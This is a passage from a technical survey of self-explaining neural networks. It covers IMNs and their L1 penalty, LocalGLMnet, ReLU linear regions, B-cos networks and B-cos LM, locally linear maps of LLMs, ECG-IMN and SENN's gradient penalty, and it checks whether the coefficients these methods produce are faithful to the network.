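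The missing terms can also contain a feature's entire effect. A network could compute x₁x₂ everywhere with w₁(x) = x₂ and both the intercept and w₂ at zero. The derivative with respect to x₂ is then 0 + x₁ × 1 = x₁, all of it from the change in w₁. A zero coefficient in an IMN means that the feature has no term of its own in the final sum, but the backbone may still use the feature to compute the other coefficients.

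Coefficients match the gradient exactly when the missing terms, which come from changes in the coefficients and intercept, add up to zero. This happens when the coefficients and intercept are constant, but it can also happen when they vary. For example, the tangent to x₁x₂ has coefficients w = (x₂, x₁) and intercept −x₁x₂, which all change from point to point. In the derivative with respect to x₁, the intercept contributes −x₂ and the change in w₂ contributes +x₂, so they cancel.

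Anyone with access to the network can check for this problem by comparing the coefficients with the full gradient. Computing that gradient takes only one backward pass, the same operation that training already uses.

### What the L1 penalty makes cheap

The IMN's loss includes λ(|w₀| + |w₁| + … + |wₚ|) for each input. Kadra and colleagues penalise the whole generated vector, so the intercept counts too. To see which explanation costs least for a fixed output F, let M be the largest of 1, |x₁|, …, |xₚ|. Then

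|F| = |w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ| ≤ |w₀| + Σⱼ |wⱼ||xⱼ| ≤ M(|w₀| + Σⱼ |wⱼ|).

The sum of absolute coefficients is therefore at least |F|/M. Producing one unit of output through feature j takes a coefficient of 1/xⱼ, which is small in absolute terms when xⱼ is large. An explanation therefore reaches the minimum only if it assigns the whole output to the feature with the largest absolute value, or to the intercept if every feature has an absolute value below 1. If several are tied for largest, they can share the output.

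Hammer and colleagues illustrate the danger with a linear target, y = x₁ + 3x₂, at the point (2, 4), where y = 14. They describe a degenerate network that reports the coefficients (7, 0), and write that the L1 penalty "actively encourages this degenerate behaviour". The penalty values only partly support this claim.

| Explanation (intercept; coefficients) | L1 cost | Prediction at (3, 4), true value 15 | Prediction at (2, 5), true value 17 |
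|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients (0; 1, 3) | 4 | 15 | 17 |
| Everything on x₁ (0; 7, 0) | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| Everything on x₂ (0; 0, 3.5) | 3.5 | 14 | 17.5 |
| Everything on the intercept (14; 0, 0) | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The penalty is nearly twice as large at (7, 0) as at the true coefficients, so it pushes the network away from (7, 0). But it also pushes the network away from the true coefficients and towards (0, 3.5), where the penalty is lowest. Hammer and colleagues are therefore right that the penalty favours collapse, but onto x₂ rather than the feature they chose. The coefficients (0, 3.5) are also less harmful than (7, 0) at this point, because they only slightly overstate the effect of x₂.

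The problem is worse at (4, 2), where the output is 10. The true coefficients still have a penalty of 4, but the explanation with the lowest penalty is (2.5, 0), which leaves out the feature with the larger effect. The function and its true coefficients are the same at both points, and the feature values alone determine which feature gives the lowest penalty. In a lending model, an applicant with one very unusual feature would tend to get an explanation based on that feature, whether or not it mattered much to the score.

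Using the intercept alone gives the smallest penalty when the input is close to the average, with every standardised feature below 1 in absolute value. For two independent, normally distributed features, this happens about 47 per cent of the time. For 20 such features, it happens about once in 2,000 inputs, so collapse onto the intercept should be less likely in tables with many features. At the test point from the synthetic data with labels 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the true intercept and coefficients have a penalty of 2.54. An intercept of 0.60 alone gives the same output with less than a quarter of that penalty, and Hammer and colleagues observed a collapse onto the intercept there.

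An L1 penalty works much better in ordinary lasso regression, where one set of coefficients has to fit every row. Setting a useful feature's coefficient to zero there makes the predictions worse, so the penalty mostly removes features that add little. In an IMN, setting the coefficient to zero need not affect the predictions, because the backbone still receives the feature and can adjust the other coefficients, so a short explanation is no evidence that the network uses few features.

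Ji and colleagues warn that, without explicit constraints, the contributions inside a self-explaining network may reflect spurious correlations or interactions between features. The constraints they list include SENN's gradient constraint and an upper bound on the sum of absolute coefficients. Unlike the gradient constraint, the upper bound limits only the total size of the coefficients. Any bound loose enough to allow the true coefficients (1, 3), whose absolute values sum to 4, also allows (0, 3.5), whose absolute values sum to 3.5.

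In classification, the penalty also leaves open how to divide a difference in coefficients between the classes, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. If the income coefficients for "repays" and "defaults" must differ by 2, they could be 2 and 0, 0 and −2, or 1 and −1. The penalty is 2 and the probabilities are the same in all three cases, but someone who looks only at the coefficients for "repays" sees an effect of income in the first case and none in the second.

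The calculation identifies the explanation with the smallest penalty, which training may not reach. At (2, 4), this explanation reduces the penalty by only 0.5λ, or 0.05 at the default λ of 0.1. To minimise the penalty on every input, the backbone would also have to switch abruptly from one feature to another wherever their absolute values cross, and networks are not good at learning sharp jumps. Partial collapse, with coefficients somewhere between the true ones and those with the smallest penalty, seems more likely than full collapse. How far real IMNs collapse is an empirical question.

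### The evidence for the IMN's coefficients

Kadra and colleagues tested their explanations in several ways, and the tests differ a lot in what they could have detected.

In the half-moons test, accuracy on neighbours fell from 84 to 77 per cent as the neighbourhood grew. A formula with zero coefficients would score 50 per cent, because the two classes supply equal numbers of neighbours. If the network had generally relied on the intercept instead of the coefficients, accuracy would therefore have been close to 50 per cent, and it was well above that.

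It is much less sensitive to a collapse onto one feature. In the usual construction of this dataset, the moons are two semicircles of radius 1, one of them upside down and shifted by 1 sideways and 0.5 upwards. Without noise, a horizontal line at the average height has 84 per cent of the points on the correct side. An explanation that left out the horizontal coordinate could therefore do quite well, even though no classifier can separate the moons without that coordinate. The 84 per cent covers the whole dataset, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores for neighbours, but a single fixed line was the obvious baseline and the results don't include one.

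The broadest test used XAI-Bench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, with independent features. Kadra and colleagues compared the IMN with eight alternatives, including random weights, on five scores and three datasets. The table shows three of the scores for some of the methods. Kernel SHAP's high Shapley correlation is expected, because it estimates Shapley values by a weighted regression similar to LIME's.

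| Dataset | Score | Random | LIME | Kernel SHAP | IMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Faithfulness correlation | 0.004 | 0.882 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Linear | Shapley correlation | −0.016 | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Linear | Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.219 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Non-linear | Faithfulness correlation | −0.079 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 0.621 |
| Non-linear | Shapley correlation | −0.069 | 0.872 | 0.999 | 0.741 |
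| Non-linear | Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Piecewise | Faithfulness correlation | 0.091 | 0.929 | 0.990 | 0.841 |
| Piecewise | Shapley correlation | −0.078 | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.875 |
| Piecewise | Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.132 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

Kadra and colleagues report that the IMN won or tied seven of fifteen comparisons, the same number as Kernel SHAP. Five of the seven come from the linear dataset, where the right coefficients are the same for every input, so a backbone only has to learn constants. On the other two datasets, the IMN wins only on infidelity, and LIME has clearly better correlations. The comparison also isn't quite like for like, because the IMN and TabNet explain their own predictions, while the other explainers described a separately trained network.

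These results do count against a complete collapse, because correlations fall when features disappear from the explanation. If the true weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, an explanation that keeps only the strongest feature has a correlation of 0.71 with them, and one that keeps only a weaker feature has a lower correlation. The IMN's correlation on the linear data is much higher, at 0.987.

Infidelity is the only score here that could have detected coefficients of the wrong size. The IMN does well on it, but how well is hard to judge because the comparison lacks the most relevant baseline, an explanation with all coefficients set to zero. Random weights are easier to beat, since large wrong coefficients usually produce larger errors than zero coefficients. On the piecewise data, where the true function is flat except at its jumps, near-zero coefficients could also have low infidelity. The IMN's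 low infidelity and fairly high correlations on that dataset would be consistent with coefficients that are in roughly the right order but too small.

Hammer and colleagues later repeated the benchmark with their own training and tuning, using ten random seeds. On the piecewise data, the IMN's Shapley correlation was only 0.34, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.19, while LIME had 0.82 ± 0.01 on a network with the same type of backbone. The IMN's scaled infidelity was 3.95, no better than LIME's 3.20. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to say why the IMN did so much worse the second time. But the wide interval suggests that the quality of its explanations varied considerably between seeds, as one would expect if the training loss doesn't determine the coefficients. The ranking scores mostly did not distinguish the IMN from its regularised version, so anyone relying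 on them could easily have missed the problem.

Two further tests concern whole datasets. Kadra and colleagues trained an IMN on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and ranked the features by their average absolute contribution. Capital gains came first, followed by education level (coded as a number), age and weekly working hours. They then removed the top five features in turn and measured the fall in performance. Removing the IMN's top-ranked feature caused the largest fall, and the falls for the other four shrank in rank order. The falls did not follow the rankings from SHAP, CatBoost (a method based on decision trees), TabNet or a single decision tree.

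That is decent evidence for the ranking but weak evidence for the coefficients, because taking absolute values discards their signs and averaging over thousands of people hides errors for individuals. A network that reversed the sign of every person's age coefficient, and adjusted the intercept to keep each prediction the same, would produce the same ranking.

The census data also contain a simple case of underdetermination. Education appears twice, once as a category and once as a number that encodes the same categories. The IMN ranked the numeric version second and the categorical version ninth, whereas the decision tree ranked the numeric version twelfth and the categorical version third. The removal test can't show which ranking is right, because removing one version leaves the other.

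The task in the mushroom dataset is to tell edible from poisonous species, and odour alone allows more than 98.5 per cent accuracy. Kadra and colleagues present it as a success that the IMN ranked the test mushrooms perfectly and gave odour the largest impact. However, the dataset is very poorly suited to detecting collapse, because a faithful explanation would also assign nearly all the impact to one feature. They also adapted the IMN to photographs and judged by eye that the larger coefficients fell on descriptive parts of the objects, but this check can't establish whether those coefficients have the right size or sign.

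None of these tests compares the coefficients with the network's own gradient or with known coefficients that change from input to input. Either comparison would have been a more direct check.

### LocalGLMnet and the constant intercept

Two actuaries had already published a network of almost the same form. Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, started from generalised linear models, which insurers use to set premiums. Such a model applies a linear formula to a transformed average, for example the logarithm of the expected number of claims. LocalGLMnet keeps the formula but lets a neural network compute the coefficients:

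g(μ(x)) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ(x)xⱼ,

where μ(x) is the expected outcome and g is the transformation. Unlike in an IMN, the intercept β₀ is the same for every input.

Richman and Wüthrich acknowledge that the data don't fully determine the coefficients. If the network learned βⱼ(x) = xₖ/xⱼ, the term βⱼ(x)xⱼ would equal xₖ, and feature j would get the credit for feature k. The (7, 0) example, from five years earlier, works the same way. They report finding no such problem in their tests, and suggest that the model's form largely guides the fitting.

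A plausible reason for their good experience is that a smooth network can hardly learn the ratio xₖ/xⱼ as a coefficient, while the faithful solution is simple. The ratio grows without bound as xⱼ approaches zero and changes sign when xⱼ does. If the two features are independent and standard normal, about 6 per cent of inputs would need a coefficient above 10 in absolute value.

This protection is weaker in an IMN, which differs from the basic LocalGLMnet by adding an intercept that varies with the input and an L1 penalty. Both changes make collapse easier. The intercept can absorb the whole prediction, w₀(x) = F(x), without dividing by anything. The L1 penalty favours whichever feature has a large value, which avoids the inputs where dividing would make the coefficient explode.

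Richman and Wüthrich also ran a more direct test than any in the IMN paper. They generated 100,000 training rows with eight features and the expected outcome

½x₁ − ¼x₂² + ½|x₃|sin(2x₃) + ½x₄x₅ + ⅛x₅²x₆,

plus noise with variance 1. Features x₇ and x₈ have no effect, although x₈ has a correlation of 0.5 with x₂. On new data, LocalGLMnet's mean squared error was 1.005, against 0.996 for the true function and 1.527 for a plain linear model. The coefficient of x₁ stayed close to ½ and those of x₇ and x₈ scattered around zero. Plots of the contributions βⱼ(x)xⱼ recovered the quadratic curve for x₂ and the sine-like curve for x₃.

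The interactions were less clear-cut. The term ⅛x₅²x₆ could belong to x₅, with the coefficient ⅛x₅x₆, or to x₆, with the coefficient ⅛x₅², or be split between them in any proportion. In the fitted network, the interaction appeared in the coefficient of x₅, and the coefficient of x₆ showed no significant dependence on any feature. Richman and Wüthrich state that the split is not identifiable. If the whole term went to x₅, x₆ would have a coefficient of zero, even though at x₅ = 2 the outcome rises by ½ for each unit of x₆, the same rate as for x₁.

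To check whether a feature is irrelevant, Richman and Wüthrich add columns of pure noise to the data and compare the other features' coefficients with how much the noise coefficients fluctuate. On about 610,000 French motor insurance records, the noise coefficients had a standard deviation of about 0.05. The coefficients for the car's power and an area code were hard to distinguish from this noise, and another column, population density, almost fully determined the area code. A feature with a small coefficient may still influence the other coefficients, so Richman and Wüthrich recommend refitting the model without it. When they did, the error on new data fell slightly. As with ROAR, this result comes from a refitted network, not the original one.

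Because the intercept is constant, even a LocalGLMnet that has learned the true function perfectly will usually have coefficients that differ from its slopes. For the term −¼x₂², the coefficient is −¼x₂, but the slope is −½x₂, twice as large. For the sine term at x₃ = 1.5, the coefficient is +0.07, but the slope is −1.41. The contribution of x₃ is exactly right, at 0.11, but someone who used the coefficient to predict the effect of a small increase in x₃ would get the direction wrong.

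More training data wouldn't fix this. If the coefficients equalled the gradient everywhere, the formula would require

f(x) − β₀ = Σⱼ xⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ,

with f on the transformed scale. By a theorem of Euler's, this holds only if doubling every feature doubles f(x) − β₀, and the only functions that are smooth at zero and have this property are linear ones. For any other smooth function, the coefficients of a LocalGLMnet must disagree with its gradient somewhere. An IMN doesn't have this limitation, because its intercept can take the value f(x) − Σⱼ xⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ and leave the slopes to the coefficients. But the prediction loss is the same whether it does so or not, and the L1 penalty can make it more expensive.

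## Does an exact linear map of a network at one input explain it?

The arithmetic of many deep networks gives a linear formula that reproduces the output exactly at a given input, so nobody has to generate or fit one. In a ReLU network, the formula also holds in a region around the input, but in the image and language models that researchers have rewritten as a single matrix, it generally holds only at that input.

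### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with two hidden units,

z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 and z₂ = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 1,

and the output f = max(0, z₁) + 2 max(0, z₂). Each unit is either on (z is positive) or off, so there are four cases.

| Units that are on | Formula for f |
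|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | −6 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ |
| Second only | 2 + 8x₁ − 6x₂ |
| Both | −4 + 11x₁ − 2x₂ |

At (1, 2), z₁ is 5 and z₂ is −1, so only the first unit is on and the output is 5. The linear formula at this input, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6, also gives the exact output at (1.1, 2.1), which is 5.7. But if x₁ rises above 1.25 while x₂ stays at 2, the second unit switches on and the coefficients change from (3, 4) to (11, −2), so the effect of x₂ changes sign. At (1.5, 2) the output is 8.5, but the original formula gives 6.5.

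The same reasoning works for deeper networks. If the on/off states in the first layer stay fixed, that layer's outputs are linear in x, so the sums in the second layer are linear too, and so on up to the output. Each unit's state then corresponds to one linear inequality in x. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides and no dents. There the network is exactly one linear function, whose coefficients equal the gradient. In a classifier, this applies to the logits.

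Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) turned this into an explanation method called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. It records which units are on, multiplies the weight matrices with the other units deleted, and reads off the intercept and coefficients. A network with N hidden units could have up to 2^N on/off patterns, but far fewer occur in practice. They counted 266 of about 4.2 million possible patterns in a network with 22 hidden units, trained on 20,000 points with two features. They also counted patterns in two networks with ten hidden units each, and found 78 of a possible 1,024 in one that separated pictures of ankle boots from bags, and 23 in one that separated coats from pullovers. Constraining the weights to be non-negative and sparse reduced these counts to 3 and 18, with almost no change in test accuracy.

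They compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test pictures from each task. OpenBox matched the networks' predictions exactly, as it must, while LIME's were far off for coats and pullovers. Their comparison of neighbouring pictures is more informative. For about half of the pictures, OpenBox's coefficients pointed in the same direction as those for the nearest neighbour (a cosine similarity of 1), because both pictures lay on the same linear piece. LIME's similarities were clearly lower. But even in networks with only ten hidden units, a picture and its nearest neighbour often lay on different pieces.

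### How far a piece reaches

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculate how far an input can move in any direction before a unit switches. On the current piece every z is linear in x, so the distance to the boundary where z = 0 is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances:

radius(x) = min over hidden units of |z| / ‖∇z‖.

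In the two-unit example, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5. The distances are 5/5 = 1 and 1/5 = 0.2, so the radius is 0.2. This is the limit in the worst direction, and the formula may hold much further in others. If only x₁ changes, it can rise by 0.25 or fall by 1.67 before either unit switches.

To enlarge the radius, Lee and colleagues first subtract λ × radius from the training loss. That is hard to optimise because only one unit at a time determines the radius. They then use the fact that multiplying a unit's weights and bias by a constant leaves its distance unchanged. If every |z| is at least 1, small gradients are enough to guarantee a large radius. Their final penalty, ROLL (robust local linearity), averages

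‖∇z‖² + C max(0, 1 − |z|)

over the units where this quantity is largest, or over all of them. The constant C sets how strongly the penalty pushes |z| towards 1 or more. It needs no labels.

| Network and data | Training | Test accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 |
| | ROLL | 98% | 0.0092 |
| | ROLL, larger C | 97% | 0.0297 |
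| Recurrent, spoken vowels | Ordinary | 98% | 0.00006 |
| | ROLL | 98% | 0.00021 |
| | ROLL, other settings | 97% | 0.00125 |

The median radius for digits grew fifteenfold at the same accuracy but was still very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single grey level out of 255 moves the picture by 0.004, which is more than the ordinary network's median radius. Changing all 784 pixels by one level moves it by 0.11, more than any of the medians. In the ordinary network, each of the 10,000 test digits lay on a piece of its own, whereas Chu and colleagues found shared pieces in their tiny networks. With the strongest penalty, the digits still occupied 8,523 pieces.

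A small radius doesn't prove that the explanation is bad, because the output is continuous across a boundary and neighbouring pieces may have nearly the same coefficients. In the two-unit example, the original piece's formula is off by only 0.4 at (1.3, 2), just past the boundary. A large network has so many units that a short step can switch several, but each switch may change the slope only slightly. The certified radius gives the distance within which the explanation has no error, whereas neighbourhood fidelity also measures the size of the error beyond it.

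Lee and colleagues came closer to measuring that on photographs from 256 classes, using a large residual network (a deep network whose layers add to their inputs). They compared the gradient at each photograph with gradients at nearby points, summing the absolute differences. The largest change they found around each photograph had a median of 1,118 with ordinary training and 1,047 with ROLL, at nearly identical accuracy. The reduction is only 6 per cent, and some of it may come from smaller gradients overall, because the penalty shrinks the hidden units' gradients and the score does not correct for gradient size. On the digits, a training step with the full penalty took about twenty times as long as an ordinary one. An approximation that samples a few input features cut this to slightly over twice as long.

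Linear pieces also change without any such penalty. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) examines grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after fitting its training data. It found that late in training, the pieces around training points grew while the boundaries between pieces gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that networks usually have fewer pieces near the data when trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters. In an experiment on half-moons data, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) found that an ordinary classifier had more pieces than three networks with other training objectives, and that its pieces were more elongated, which means a smaller certified radius for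 a given area.

These changes should help explanations of typical inputs more than those of borderline ones. A loan applicant who narrowly missed approval is close to the decision boundary, where a small change in income or debt would be most likely to change the coefficients.

### B-cos networks and the frozen cosine

The formula for a ReLU network usually includes an intercept, which comes from the biases, the constants that each layer adds. Without biases, the output would be just a matrix times the input. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, remove the biases and also replace the usual weighted sum in each unit with

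|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × w·x,

where the weight vector w has length 1 and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B shrinks the output when the input and the weights point in different directions.

For a unit with B = 2 and w = (1, 0), the input x = (3, 4) gives a weighted sum of 3, a cosine of 0.6 and an output of 1.8. Freezing the cosine at 0.6 makes the unit linear with coefficients (0.6, 0), which also give 1.8 for this input. Freezing the cosines in every unit turns each layer into a matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x.

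But the cosine changes with the input, so the frozen coefficients are not the unit's derivatives. For positive x₁, the unit computes x₁²/√(x₁² + x₂²), whose gradient at (3, 4) is (0.984, −0.288).

| Coefficients | At (3, 4), true value 1.80 | At (4, 4), true value 2.83 | At (3, 5), true value 1.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (0.6, 0) | 1.80 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Gradient (0.984, −0.288) | 1.80 | 2.78 | 1.51 |

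Both sets of coefficients reproduce the output without an intercept, but the frozen ones give x₂ no effect, even though raising x₂ lowers the output by turning the input away from the weights. As in an IMN, the full derivative is the coefficients W(x) plus a term for how they change with x. *DAVE* (2026) uses this split to explain vision transformers. It discards the second term and averages the first over altered copies of the image. This may give a steadier picture of what the model did with the image, but predicting how the model would respond to a change in the image requires the discarded term.

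A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it comes close only when the weights and input point in nearly the same direction. Training the network to produce large outputs for the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. The frozen coefficients for a class, which form its row of W(x), often look like the object in the photograph. Böhle and colleagues call this a similarity-based explanation. In a ReLU network the exact coefficients are the true gradient, but people usually find them hard to read. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) extend the B-cos design to networks that process graphs such as molecules. They note that rewriting a ReLU network in this form doesn't generally give its weights a similarity interpretation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reports meaningful alignment between weights and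 inputs in standard pretrained networks, which partly contradicts this.

To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged photographs of different classes in three-by-three grids and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the correct photograph. The B-cos contributions scored close to the maximum and beat LIME, gradients and several other methods. But this test measures only where the contributions fall, not whether the output changes as predicted when the input is changed.

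Later work extended the approach to more kinds of network. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, added normalisation and attention layers, and Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted trained networks into B-cos networks. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the approach to image generation. *FaCT* (2025) combines it with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a limited number of candidate concepts, so that the contributions come from concepts instead of pixels.

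Exact explanations can still mislead people who read medical images. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces grid patterns in the explanations to layers that shrink an image by, for example, keeping only every second or third value. The patterns accurately reflect the network's arithmetic, but a doctor could mistake them for something in the patient's chest.

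### Language models as one matrix

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the input changes. They converted BERT, a language model often used to classify text, by removing its biases, replacing its linear layers with B-cos layers (B = 1.5) and training it further on each task. They then masked the words with the largest contributions and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaging over masks of 10 to 90 per cent of the text. A larger drop counts as a better result for the explanation.

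| Explanation of the converted BERT | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen matrix × input | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| Gradient × input | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |

The frozen matrix did better than the gradient on all three tasks. This doesn't contradict the two-feature example, because masking words is a large change, and Han and colleagues had already found that the best method depends on the kind of change. The score also depends only on the ranking of the words, not on the size of their contributions.

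The conversion also changes the model. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point or less on two tasks and by 4.2 points on film reviews. With B = 2.5, the exact explanation describes a more biased model, which classified 74 per cent of posts containing the word "black" as hateful or offensive, compared with 53 per cent for ordinary BERT and 49 per cent in the human labels.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, leaves the model's weights alone. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by an embedding, a long list of numbers. Golden computes the output for a given text as usual, then freezes three kinds of term at their values for that text:

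1. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size. Golden freezes the divisor and keeps the vector.
2. In the Llama models, the activation step multiplies two quantities computed from the same vector x, Swish(Wx) and Zx, where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Golden freezes Swish(Wx) and keeps Zx.
3. Attention layers combine information from different tokens in a weighted sum. Golden freezes the attention weights and keeps the information they multiply.

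Everything that remains is linear, and these models have no biases. The output embedding, from which the model predicts the next token, is therefore the sum of the input token embeddings, each multiplied by its own matrix. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, so it has more than nine million coefficients. The typical reconstruction error was about a millionth of the output's spread in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit. Golden obtained similar results for several model families, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

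Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of the model's true partial derivatives, by the input did not reproduce the output. The normalisation step shows why. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). With the length frozen at 5, the coefficients for the first output are (0.2, 0), and multiplying them by the input gives 0.6. The true gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying it by the input gives 0. But stretching the input by 1 per cent leaves the output at 0.6, as the true gradient correctly predicts, while the frozen coefficients predict a rise to 0.606. The same coefficients cannot both reproduce the output and predict this change because, as in LocalGLMnet, the formula has no intercept that can vary with the input.

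The matrix also depends on what is frozen. In the activation step, Golden could have frozen Zx and part of Swish and kept Wx, which would have given a different matrix with an equally accurate reconstruction. Similarly, for the function x₁x₂ at (1, 2), freezing x₂ gives 2x₁ and freezing x₁ gives x₂, and both equal 2. A reconstruction error of one in a million therefore can't show which matrix better describes the effect of each token.

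Golden acknowledges that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance from the input, because the model's function is highly curved. He considers this less important for language models because their inputs are discrete tokens, which can't change gradually. But people want to know what would happen if a word were different. Replacing "Marin" in his example "The bridge out of Marin is the" would change the attention weights, divisors and activations that the matrices hold fixed.

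The closest he comes to testing the matrices on new text is a pilot experiment in steering, or changing a model's output by intervening in its activity. He took a matrix computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" partway through a model, applied it to the embeddings of another prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activity. A prompt about a painting then produced a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests the matrix carries information about the phrase, but it doesn't test whether the matrix predicts how the unmodified model would respond to the new prompt.

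Using the true Jacobian would solve only part of the problem, because its usable range is shorter where the function curves more (*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, 2026).

### Electrocardiograms

*ECG-IMN* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2026) applies the IMN design to electrocardiograms. At the higher of two sampling rates, a ten-second recording contains 5,000 values from each of 12 leads, so the backbone generates 60,000 coefficients and an intercept. The best reported version at that rate separated heart attacks from normal recordings with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.979 for an ordinary network. The design guarantees only that the contributions and the intercept add up to the logit, although Thambawita and colleagues describe the explanations as "faithful by design".

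It also lets the coefficients collapse without penalty. The L1 penalty covers the coefficients but not the intercept, which the network computes from the backbone's averaged features, so the network could set all 60,000 coefficients to zero and put the whole prediction into the intercept. The pressure to do this may be weak, as the penalty's weight is only 0.0001. A version without the decoder that normally generates the coefficients performed at about chance level. If that version kept the intercept branch, its failure suggests that training doesn't easily reach the collapsed solution. Comparing the intercept with the total logit on the test recordings would be a simple way to check for collapse.

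For display, the method sums contributions within short time windows, for example half a second. This removes rapid oscillations, but it can also hide large positive and negative contributions that cancel out. An accompanying web application lets a clinician delete a lead or a time segment and see the new probability. Comparing the actual change in probability with the change the contributions predict could test them directly, but the paper's quantitative results cover diagnostic performance instead. Two of its authors, Hammer and Thambawita, also helped propose local fidelity regularisation.

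## Does matching the coefficients to the gradient make them faithful?

Unlike an IMN, a SENN is trained with a penalty that ties its coefficients to the network's gradient. If the penalty is zero at an input, the coefficients correctly give the effect of a very small change to that input. They may still be wrong for a change large enough to be useful, and a nearly identical input may get very different coefficients.

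### From a linear model to a penalty

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted a network that looks like a linear model to also behave like one near each input. The network computes f = Σᵢ θᵢzᵢ, where z = h(x) are the concept values. If the coefficients θ are constant, the derivative of f with respect to concept i is θᵢ. When θ varies with the input, they want this to stay approximately true, so that θ(x) ≈ ∇_z f.

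That condition is hard to enforce directly, because f depends on x through θ(x) as well as through the concepts. They therefore use the chain rule, ∇ₓf = ∇_z f · J(x), where J(x) is the Jacobian of h, the matrix of rates at which each concept changes with each input feature. Putting θ(x) in place of ∇_z f gives the penalty

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times this penalty, plus a separate term for learning the concepts.

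With tabular data the features can serve as the concepts. J(x) is then the identity matrix, and the penalty is the distance between the gradient and the coefficients, ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖. For example, suppose a network computes x₁x₂ with coefficients (x₂, 0). At (1, 2) its gradient is (2, 1) but its coefficients are (2, 0), so the penalty is 1.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the gradient to stay close to θ(x₀) throughout a neighbourhood of x₀, but their penalty compares the two only at x₀.

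### What a zero penalty proves

If the model's intercept can vary freely, as in an IMN, any smooth function can be written with zero penalty by setting the coefficients equal to its gradient and letting the intercept make up the rest of the output.

So the penalty doesn't restrict which functions the network can learn. It does improve on the IMN's loss alone, which leaves the choice of coefficients open. With the penalty, the gradient determines the coefficients, and the output then determines the intercept.

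The function can still bend as sharply as it could without the penalty. For f = sin(100x), the coefficient that makes the penalty zero is 100 at x = 0 and −100 at x = 0.031. Both values are correct gradients, but neither helps much in predicting the output a short distance away.

The SENN formula is usually written without an intercept, and a zero penalty then does restrict the function. As with LocalGLMnet, Euler's theorem requires the output to double whenever every feature doubles. Even this restriction doesn't make the coefficients stable, as the function f(x) = ‖x‖, the distance of x from the origin, shows. Its gradient is x/‖x‖. Using the gradient as the coefficients gives

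θ(x)·x = (x·x)/‖x‖ = ‖x‖,

so the formula is exact and the penalty is zero everywhere except at the origin, where the gradient doesn't exist. Yet the coefficients are (1, 0) at the point (0.01, 0), (0, 1) at (0, 0.01) and (−1, 0) at (−0.01, 0). A step of 0.02 reverses the sign of the first coefficient. At a distance r from the origin the coefficients can change at a rate of 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks.

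The penalty misses this because the changes in the coefficients cancel out in the gradient, much as they do for the tangent to x₁x₂. When x moves around the origin, θ changes in a direction perpendicular to x.

Learned concepts create another loophole. The concept encoder could compute the whole prediction as its first concept, h₁(x) = f(x), with a coefficient of 1, and give every other concept a coefficient of 0. The penalty would be zero and the coefficients perfectly stable, but the explanation would only restate the prediction. The reconstruction loss doesn't rule this out, because the other concepts could still hold enough information to reconstruct the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave the coefficient network more capacity than the encoder, which probably makes this solution harder to learn.

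### The cost of differentiating a gradient

The SENN penalty contains a gradient, and training has to differentiate the penalty, so each training step involves differentiating twice:

1. A forward pass computes the coefficients and the output.
2. A backward pass computes ∇ₓf, the gradient with respect to the input.
3. The penalty compares this gradient with the coefficients.
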